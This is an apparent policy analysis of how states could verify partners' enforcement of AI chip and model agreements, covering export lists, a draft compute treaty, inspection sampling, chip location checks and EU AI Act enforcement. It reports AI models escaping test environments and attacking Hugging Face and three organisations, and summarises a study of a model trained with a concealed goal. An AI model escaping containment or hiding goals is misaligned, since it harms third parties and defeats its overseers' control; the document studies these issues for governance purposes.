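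The raw volume of diverted chips is a poor measure for judging a country, because one that hosts ten times as many chips will probably lose more of them, even with better officials. Malaysia has also done much of what a cooperative partner would do. It adopted a permit rule under American pressure and has seized 102 servers, though it has announced no charges. Thailand got the same label, and BIS has published nothing that would let an outsider compare the two countries.

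### Quick rules and published criteria

The first argument for a blunt list is that it can take effect quickly. BIS filed the November rule for public inspection three days before it took effect, which left buyers little time to stockpile. Buyers had a long warning of the Dutch and Japanese equipment controls of 2023, and they used it to stockpile. The Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to comply, and they and their governments used the time to lobby against it.

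There are also reasons to keep the evidence and criteria for listing a country secret. The best evidence of diversion may come from intelligence or an open criminal case, and publishing it could warn the smugglers. Published criteria also encourage governments to focus on meeting the criteria rather than fixing the problem, as the Peddling Peril Index suggests, since a country can earn points on it for a line on a website. Separately, buyers in a listed country can still get chips under licence, so BIS can correct a bad listing by approving honest buyers if it has enough officers to process the applications.

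However, a government that doesn't know why it is on the list can't fix the problem, so it has less incentive to enforce controls. In the earlier example of a re-export hub, enforcing a ban cost $110 million and the penalty for doing nothing was $500 million. If the hub is already paying the penalty, enforcement is worth the money only if it raises the chance of getting off the list by at least 22 percentage points. With no published way off, a finance minister might expect almost no increase. The threat of further penalties still gives the hub some reason to enforce, but it works much better when the hub knows what would trigger them.

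Malaysia passed the permit rule Washington wanted and was put on the list 16 months later. Unlisted countries such as the Philippines and Vietnam could conclude that they would gain little by cooperating, and more from a large order from an American cloud company or a large investment in the United States. Supporters of the list can answer that Malaysia's rule came late and that its officials still couldn't account for chips that had left the country. That criticism may be fair, but it would be much more useful to Malaysia if the United States issued it as a written finding with a remedy.

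BIS drafted similar criteria in 2007, when it proposed a category of "destinations of diversion concern." The proposal would have considered how much trade passed through a country, how good its export controls were, and whether its government cooperated with American efforts to stop shipments. These factors roughly separate a country's exposure to diversion from its ability and willingness to prevent it, whereas the single phrase about diversion risk combines all three.

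BIS could list a country overnight and still apply criteria if it had to justify the listing afterward. Within, say, 90 days, it would have to give the country its reasons, with any intelligence removed, and the steps that would end the listing. FATF usually gives governments a year to improve before it lists them, which would be far too long for goods that can leave in an afternoon. But BIS could copy FATF's exit process, with agreed actions and a visit to confirm them, almost unchanged. For Malaysia, the steps might include a register of imported AI servers and a decision on whether to prosecute over the two airport seizures. BIS would have to explain what the problem is in Brazil before it could set steps there.

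## Checking a partner's enforcement of a compute agreement

The country list of November 2026 is based on one government's judgment of the others. Under a compute agreement, each member would promise to control its own AI chips, and the other members would need a way to check that it did. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted terms precise enough to test.

### The terms of a draft treaty

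In an early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) called for a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute and for negotiations to create an agency to enforce it. The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that expects AI far smarter than people to threaten human extinction. Their draft would halt progress towards such AI, which is far more than any government has proposed, but its rules on chips could also serve a narrower agreement.

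Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its Executive Council. A technical body would collect declarations from every member. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would have no oversight.

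Each state would also have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would move the chips into declared buildings and register their location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction.

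| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Draft's target for finding clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | About 1 day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume that chips run at half their top speed, and would roughly triple at the pace DeepSeek achieved with V3.

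The treaty gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips, but Scher and colleagues expect the smallest clusters to take up to two years to find. A willing state with good investigators could therefore be in breach for most of two years, and it would look to outsiders much like a state that was not trying. Staged deadlines would avoid this problem.

### A company's breach or the state's

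Outsiders need to establish whether the chips are where the register lists them and doing only permitted work, and whether the state's own officials would catch a company that cheated. Checking the chips doesn't settle the second question, because a state can pass when nobody has yet tried to cheat, and can fail when a single smuggling gang has got past a competent customs service.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the RAND think tank, suggests a way to tell a company's own breach from one that its government supports. The agreement could require host governments to report violations on their territory, which they should normally discover before foreign inspectors do. If the government reports the company, the company probably acted alone. If it stays silent, the government becomes a suspect too.

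A state may also report no violations because its police noticed nothing. Verifiers would still have to send the state a specific tip and see whether it acted.

Baker and colleagues also point out that a party that cheats will choose the method least likely to be noticed. It might lie about what a declared data centre is computing, run extra work there without declaring it, or hide a cluster elsewhere. The chance of catching a violation therefore depends mostly on the agreement's weakest check.

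### Matching the register against sales

Owners and governments fill in the register themselves, so verifiers need records kept by someone else. Scher and colleagues would use several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If sales come to 215,000 chips after subtracting approved transfers and certified destructions, but the register lists only 211,000, verifiers have the serial numbers and last known buyers of 4,000 chips to ask about.

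Nuclear inspectors do similar accounting. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the IAEA's methods one by one for their use in AI. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can identify them by serial number, without measurement error.

The comparison fails when chips reach a country without appearing in its sales records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and a register built from sales to China would omit them all. Those chips should show up as a shortage in the countries they passed through, but only if every one of those countries keeps a register.

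A country that makes its own chips also controls the sales records, so foreign verifiers would have to monitor its factories instead. The draft treaty provides for such monitoring from the first stage of production. Outside China, verifiers would have few sites to monitor, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors and two or three companies dominate the supply of memory those processors need.

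Missing chips are also evidence of how well the state enforces the agreement. A government that finds and reports the 4,000 missing chips itself has shown both the capacity and the will to enforce it. If the government learns of them from foreigners, it has to explain why it did not find them first.

### Trade figures and cloud customers

Mirror trade statistics are a rougher check, but analysts can use them without access to the country. They compare what one country reports selling to another with what the buyer reports importing. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values usually leave out, so the buyer's figure should be slightly higher. A lower figure may mean that importers are declaring servers as something else, as shippers did at Kuala Lumpur's airport.

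Mirror statistics are too coarse to find a forbidden cluster. At $30,000 each, 1,000 H100s cost $30 million, which is 1.5 percent of a hub's server imports if it imports $2 billion of servers a year. Differences in timing and valuation could easily hide that much. The figures also depend on governments reporting honestly, and the gaps that KSE found in Hong Kong's exports to Russia show how wrong they can be. Mirror statistics are more useful for deciding which partner's customs data deserve a closer look.

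Cloud companies have contracts, payment records and usage logs for the compute they rent out. At the speed assumed in the table, 10²⁴ operations take about 280,000 H100-hours, so a regulator could ignore customers who rent much less and examine the rest. It would have to add up each customer's use across all providers, which is hard when customers rent through shell companies.

A cheat may lose little by splitting a training run across many sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with minimal losses. They therefore want checks to cover small sites as well as large ones.

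Usage logs show who paid and how busy the chips were, but not what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues propose having a trusted computer repeat randomly chosen segments of a declared training run and compare the results. Power meters could then show whether the chips were doing more work than declared. The declarations would contain model weights and training code, an AI company's most valuable secrets, so the equipment would have to reveal little beyond whether the run passed.

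Customer records also test the regulator, since verifiers can ask how often it has demanded them.

### How many chips inspectors must check

Someone still has to inspect the chips. If a share *p* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance that they find none missing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, they need to check *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) chips, or roughly 3/*p*.

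| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed | Missing chips in a register of 1 million | Time those chips would need to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 299 | 10,000 | About 1 day |
| 0.1% | About 2,995 | 1,000 | 12 days |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 100 | 117 days |

Losing 100 chips is equally dangerous whatever the size of a partner's register, but the loss takes more checks to detect in a larger register because it is a smaller share of the total. A hundred stolen chips are 0.5 percent of a register of 20,000, and inspectors could expect to detect the theft with about 600 checks. In a register of a million, they would need 50 times as many. Sampling therefore works much better for checking a partner with few chips than for checking the United States or China.

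The formula also assumes that the register is much larger than the sample, which may not be true in a real inspection. If a country has only 1,000 chips and one is missing, inspectors need 950 checks.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose each chip separately. In practice they would open servers, which often hold eight chips each. Checking 38 servers covers 304 chips, but if thieves took whole servers and 1 percent are gone, the chance of noticing is about 32 percent instead of 95. Inspectors would have to choose 299 servers to reach 95 percent. Choosing a few convenient buildings would lower the chance further.

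Inspectors must also recognise when a chip is missing. If an owner can pass off a relabelled chip as the missing one half the time, the sample needed to detect a 1 percent loss doubles to about 600. An owner who learns the selection in advance can hide losses more effectively by borrowing chips from another hall. The 14-day notice for transfers helps, because any unannounced move between selection and visit would itself be a breach.

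Honest mistakes in a chip register can cause false alarms. If clerks have entered 0.5 percent of the chips wrongly, a random sample of 299 has a 78 percent chance of including at least one error even when nobody has stolen anything. Inspectors would have to follow up each error they find, and how well the state explains its errors is useful evidence about its officials. No sample drawn from the register can reveal chips that were never on it.

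### Files, joint visits and test shipments

An agreement would produce many records, including transfer approvals, refusals and reports of training runs. Teams from other members, organised like FATF's evaluators, could read a random sample to see whether officers traced the buyer's owners, asked an engineer about the equipment or ever refused a transfer. They should draw the sample from sellers' records, because a ministry's own index omits any transfer for which nobody opened a file. Such an audit would test a licensing office well, but it would miss smugglers, who don't apply for licences, and officials could tidy files before the auditors arrive.

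In a joint inspection, foreign officials can assess the partner's officers as well as the chips. While comparing serial numbers, they can notice whether those officers have been to the site before and have the authority to open every room.

Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host state would have to grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, to a team that both it and the accuser had approved. The Executive Council would first have to agree to the inspection by consensus. Since its first members would be the United States and China, either could block a search of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, a search goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it.

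Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make up for this. Smaller members would have no veto, so the rules would be toughest on the states with the least compute.

Twenty-four hours is also long enough to load 13 servers, or about 100 chips, onto a lorry. The draft would let officials from another member watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, but they would need the host's police to cooperate.

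Test shipments under false papers could show whether foreign training has worked, and they would also be the most direct way to learn whether a partner's officers stop violations. A customs service that stops only 74 percent of such shipments has a 5 percent chance of stopping ten out of ten, so a partner could pass all ten tests and still miss a good deal of smuggling. It would take 59 interceptions in a row to rule out an interception rate below 95 percent with the same confidence.

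An undercover smuggling test may overstate how well a state enforces the agreement, because word of the test can leak and real smugglers may use more convincing papers. Scher and colleagues expect cross-border undercover operations to raise concerns about sovereignty, so they would leave most of these operations to domestic police. The state would then still be assessing its own enforcement, unless foreign officials at least chose the dates and ports.

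### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Inspectors would have much less to do if chips could prove where they were. The main technical method for proving location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply takes one millisecond for the round trip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. A cheater can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

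Each extra millisecond a chip takes to reply adds 150 kilometres to its possible distance from the server, and slow cables and the chip's own computing take up some of that time. Hong Kong is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a server in Kuala Lumpur could rule out that a chip is in Hong Kong if the reply arrived within 16 milliseconds. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. That might be possible with a fast connection inside the city, but it leaves little room for delay. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip.

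The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can answer checks from an office in Kuala Lumpur while the chip runs in Shenzhen. Baker and colleagues describe the record of such security features as mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module, and Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024.

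A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be stolen, broken or switched off. Current chips would also need new firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware), which owners could refuse to install. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the check with security updates that owners want.

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require checks on the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to do this under the bill: inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips, which would be the strictest.

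The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

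Foster's account is believable because timing a reply is simple. But it leaves open the harder question of whether a company can protect a location check from a government that wants to break it. Baker and colleagues note that stronger security can slow a chip down or delay its release, which gives chip companies a commercial reason to resist.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser than discussions of chip tracking suggest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, using techniques that were feasible when the bill became law. "Periodic" audits at the buyer's site would count as such a mechanism.

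Rehman objects that periodic visits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them and defeat the sampling. Commerce could fix this by specifying random visits when it writes the rules. In November 2026, lawmakers were considering the act and two other chip security bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. They expected the final text of the defence bill in December.

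### Would technical checks make partners matter less?

In the most ambitious version, chips would block forbidden work or stop running without a regularly renewed electronic licence. Verifiers would then depend much less on a partner's customs officers, prosecutors or honesty, so a state with few licensing officers could join on the same terms as one with many.

Even simple location checks would narrow the search. If a hub had 100,000 chips and 99 percent of them responded to the check, its police would have only 1,000 to look for. Large sites with known owners, like those in the Gulf agreements, would be even easier to monitor, because a few inspectors and power meters could cover them.

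The technology is not ready for this, however. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they introduced them immediately, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They also put the cost of replacing four million insecure H100 chips at $120 billion.

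Baker and colleagues think that until better technology exists, the methods states could use soonest are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might talk. But employees will only talk to foreign inspectors if their own government does not punish them for it, so whistleblowing and interviews depend on the partner's willingness to cooperate, even if they require little capacity from it.

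Even with location checks, someone with legal powers in the country has to search warehouses and bring cases to court, which is why the FBI needed the Indonesian police to search for Megaspeed's chips. Chips that could be switched off remotely would reduce this dependence on local authorities, but whoever held the key could shut down chips used by the partner's hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. One proposed safeguard is to require several governments to approve any shutdown.

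Cluster size matters most when checking a partner's enforcement. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips, somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no use at 100. Many of the remaining tools for small clusters, such as mandatory reporting, undercover work and monitoring of the black market, are available mainly to domestic police.

The clusters that matter may also shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that takes 1,000 chips now would take about 37 in three years. Their draft would restrict research to slow this down, but each member would have to enforce that rule too.

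Technical checks could replace much of a partner's work at large data centres within a few years, if governments pay for the research. The partner's police would still matter for small clusters, and would matter more as training becomes cheaper. Technical checks also cannot make a state willing to provide access to sites of any size or punish owners who break the rules, and enforcement would still depend on the state doing both.

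### US-China talks in late 2026

The United States and China would have to lead any agreement of this kind. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to the newspaper article *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials quoted in the article said such talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities.

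On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China's state news agency Xinhua announced in *Urgent* (2026) that the two countries had agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The announcement did not mention training limits, chip counts or inspections.

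US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that a new dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik.

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty that starts with joint declarations and some disclosure of chip numbers, moves to secure channels and confidential reports on data centres, and only then sets binding limits. The incident channel is one of the early steps. Sharing even a rough count of chips would be a more demanding one, because each government could check the other's figures against its own intelligence.

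## Checking a partner's enforcement of rules on AI models

A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so nothing goes missing as it does when a chip is stolen. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under ten minutes. An online transfer involves no customs declaration and no shipment to intercept.

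DeepSeek published V3's weights for anyone to download. A government that objected afterwards could order websites to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies already on other people's machines. A partner state that agrees to keep a dangerous model from spreading therefore has to act before the developer releases it.

To test a model before its release, officials need the legal power to demand access to it, evaluators who can work out what it can do, and somewhere secure to run it. Testing the weights on government computers makes the government a target for thieves, while testing on the developer's computers lets the developer watch. Companies will resist handing over their most valuable secrets unless the law protects those secrets and officials keep them confidential. Someone must also have the authority to stop a release and be able to decide within days. Even then, a minister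 may be unwilling to use that authority against the country's leading AI company.

Few governments have tried to enforce rules on AI models. The US control on model weights lapsed without being enforced, and the European Union's AI Act is the largest current attempt.

### One law, with two kinds of enforcer

The AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, like the EU's sanctions on Russia, but it divides enforcement. National authorities supervise AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that screens job applicants. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which are large models that can do many different tasks and that companies build products on. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that slowed the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities apply with unequal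 resources (*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

Each EU member state had to name at least two authorities under the AI Act by 2 August 2025. One is a market surveillance authority, which can inspect a provider's documents, data and source code and impose penalties. The other is a notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that certify products. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's public list gave a national contact point for only eight of the 27 states. The list, in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of those eight as awaiting a final decision.

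The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risks, made a fuller count on 17 June 2026:

| Position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One named, or a bill or announcement pending | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
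| Neither named | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Eighteen states had still not fully complied more than ten months after the deadline, though some have probably caught up since. Poland's lower house had passed its bill six days before the count, and Germany's bill was waiting for parliament.

Cyprus and Malta finished before France and Germany, so a lack of resources does not explain the order. The count is also a poor guide to readiness. Spain has had a specialised AI agency since 2023 but falls in the middle group because its notifying authority had only been proposed. Ireland counts as complete because it gave the work to 15 existing bodies, whether or not they employ anyone who understands neural networks.

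Danish law has named the Agency for Digital Government as an AI supervisor since August 2025. Yet a year later, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that the country had not designated its supervisor and that citizens had no route for complaints. Perhaps the agency was named in law before it was ready to handle complaints.

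None of these counts covers staff. The Act requires states to give their authorities adequate money, people and equipment but sets no number, so a state can comply on paper, much as it can with Resolution 1540. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that names no authority, as it did over the sanctions directive, but it would find it much harder to prove that a named authority has too few engineers.

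### What the delay hides

National authorities will not face their hardest work until the rules for high-risk systems apply. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the EU postponed those rules in 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as machinery. The delay gives the late states at least 16 more months to hire and train people.

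Until then, however, outsiders will have little to judge these authorities by. The Act's bans on certain practices already apply, and a new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. A state without a working authority cannot enforce those bans. The number of cases each country brings would be a better early sign of its capacity than its place in the table above.

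The delay left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models untouched, and those are the powers that bear on a future agreement about models.

### Four months of the Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model, test the model through a technical connection or its source code, and order changes. In the extreme case it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, procedural rules followed on 10 August, covering how providers must give access, how the Commission appoints outside experts and how it protects confidential information.

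On paper, this covers most of what a state needs. But a recall works for a model that runs on its developer's servers and hardly works for one that people have downloaded.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), published by the French financial news site Boursorama, reports that dozens of companies received them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and saw the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

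Two incidents were the first real test of the EU AI Office's enforcement powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

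A spokesperson told Bloomberg that by 6 December the Commission had still "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

Four months without a penalty is slow compared with the ten minutes it takes to copy a model, but it is not unusual for the Commission. When the EU's rules for large online platforms took effect in 2023, the Commission opened cases against several companies within months but fined none of them in the first year. The lack of a penalty so far is therefore little evidence of whether it is willing to enforce the rules on AI models. Its tone has hardened. On 11 September a spokesman said publicly that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", which Cornelißen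 (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, called the first such remark in connection with particular incidents.

Capacity is the clearer problem. The unit responsible for the most advanced models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a slightly higher figure for safety work as a whole. With dozens of companies to question, that is at best one or two people for each. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030. The Commission has also appointed 60 outside experts, who can advise national authorities as well, but most have university jobs, so they add expertise more than working hours.

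### The gap before release

The two incidents also exposed doubt about the Commission's authority. The AI Act exempts research, and both escapes happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission cannot act on them. Others argue that a company which failed to contain a model during internal research also failed in its duty to assess risks, according to the people Stanciuc cites. If the Commission does lack authority over such tests, the EU's powers are weakest in the period when a state would have to stop a dangerous release.

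The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including claims about computing power and test results (Uuk). The Commission has the right to test models directly, but it had not announced any such test by early December, so outsiders cannot judge how well it would do so.

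Reluctance may also play a part. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a September New York Times report that the Commission's leaders had not yet decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the possible harm to Europe if other countries did not follow.

### China's filing system

China has a pre-release check that the EU lacks. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had accepted filings for 346 services.

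A 2024 technical document, since replaced by a national standard, describes the assessment. The company, or a body it hired, put at least 1,000 questions to the model from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. The questions covered 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and copyright infringement.

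This is better evidence about a partner than it first looks. China can make companies wait, has offices that process hundreds of files, and can keep a service off the market. It is the only large government that has legal authority over AI models and has used it routinely.

But China's tests mostly cover the content of a model's answers. A 90 percent pass mark allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be absurd for instructions on making a pathogen. The 2023 rules also cover only models offered to the public in China, so a laboratory could train one for itself or the state without filing anything. The EU's research exemption leaves a similar gap. A foreign government would learn from the filing list that China can enforce rules on models, but almost nothing about whether it enforces the particular rule the government cares about.

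### Auditors hired by the audited

The United States has chosen private checks. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. The plan carries out an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should measure.

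Auditors could supply expertise faster than a government can recruit it, and companies may show a contractor things that they would keep from an official. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company pays its own auditor, the same weakness as in Megaspeed's review of itself. An auditor can report a serious fault, but only a public authority can stop the release, and the accord creates no new legal power to do so. A partner judging American enforcement should therefore ask who in the government receives a bad report, and how soon.

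### What joint tests show

Some governments have practised testing models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the AI safety and security institutes of countries including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States, along with the EU. Its first three joint exercises were these:

| Exercise | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes | Test Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages |
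| February 2025 | Singapore (lead), Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | Put over 6,000 translated prompts to two open models in ten languages, to see whether their safeguards held |
| July 2025 | The same nine, with Singapore and Britain leading one part each | Test AI agents for leaks of sensitive data, fraud and hacking |

Every team in an exercise had to run the same model and score it comparably, which proved difficult. In the February exercise, safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Human reviewers and AI models also scored the same answers differently, so part of any gap between two teams came from the scoring rather than the model. The July report focused on these problems of method and warned readers not to treat its results as a measure of the models. None of the exercises was designed to rank the institutes.

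Ranking teams would take far more attempts than people tend to expect. If two equally good teams each give a model 100 tasks, and its true success rate is 40 percent, chance alone will produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between their results in 95 cases out of 100. With 1,000 tasks each, the gap would be up to about 4 points.

Access to a model can matter more than skill in auditing it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and could not see its weights or training data, failed. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that an institute limited to a public interface might miss what a less skilled team with full access would find.

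Taking part in a joint exercise shows that a state has people who can set up a model, run agreed tests and report honest figures, and this is difficult to fake over several rounds. France was the only EU member state to take part in its own name, so the exercises provide no evidence about the other 26. They also provide no evidence about punishment, because the teams used models they could already obtain, no company had anything to lose, and nobody had to decide whether to block a product. Britain's institute can be among the best in the world at finding a dangerous ability in a model and still have no power to keep that model off the market.

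### What to ask of a partner

An agreement on AI models could adapt the test shipment. Other members would plant a flaw in a model, such as a hidden instruction to disclose passwords, and give the model to the partner's evaluators without telling them what was wrong. If the evaluators found the flaw in four out of five such models, that would be direct evidence that they can detect flaws, which an organisation chart cannot provide.

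Members could also check whether a model in use is the one evaluators tested. A standard calculation turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single number in the file changes the code completely. If the evaluators record the code of the model they tested, anyone who later has the released weights can compute their code and compare the two. For a model that stays on the company's servers, inspectors would have to compute the code there.

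| Request | What a good answer would show | What it could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| The law that lets officials test and stop a model before release | Authority | Exempt models, such as military or research ones |
| Results on models with planted flaws | Skill of the evaluators | Whether a domestic company would give them the same access |
| Matching fingerprints for tested and released models | That the company did not swap the model | Versions that the company never declared |
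| An attempted break-in by a friendly team at the site where officials keep weights | Protection against outsiders | An insider who copies the weights, or a state that keeps them |
| Dated records of requests, orders, delays and fines | Readiness to act | Cases that nobody opened |

Undeclared models are the most serious gap, because every other check starts from a declared model. Limits on training compute would help, since a laboratory can hide a model file far more easily than the thousands of chips used to train it, but they would not reveal a model stolen from abroad.

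A partner's government may also hide a model itself. The EU AI Act does not cover systems built only for military or national security purposes, and states are unlikely to let foreign evaluators into their intelligence agencies. Dangerous abilities are often militarily useful, so an agreement that exempts military and national security models would leave out some of the models other members fear most.

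The dated records are the best evidence of a partner's will to enforce the rules, provided that other members can check them against information from other sources. For example, if OpenAI had told several governments about the Hugging Face break-in on the same day, the date of each government's first formal question would be better evidence of its will than its statutes are.
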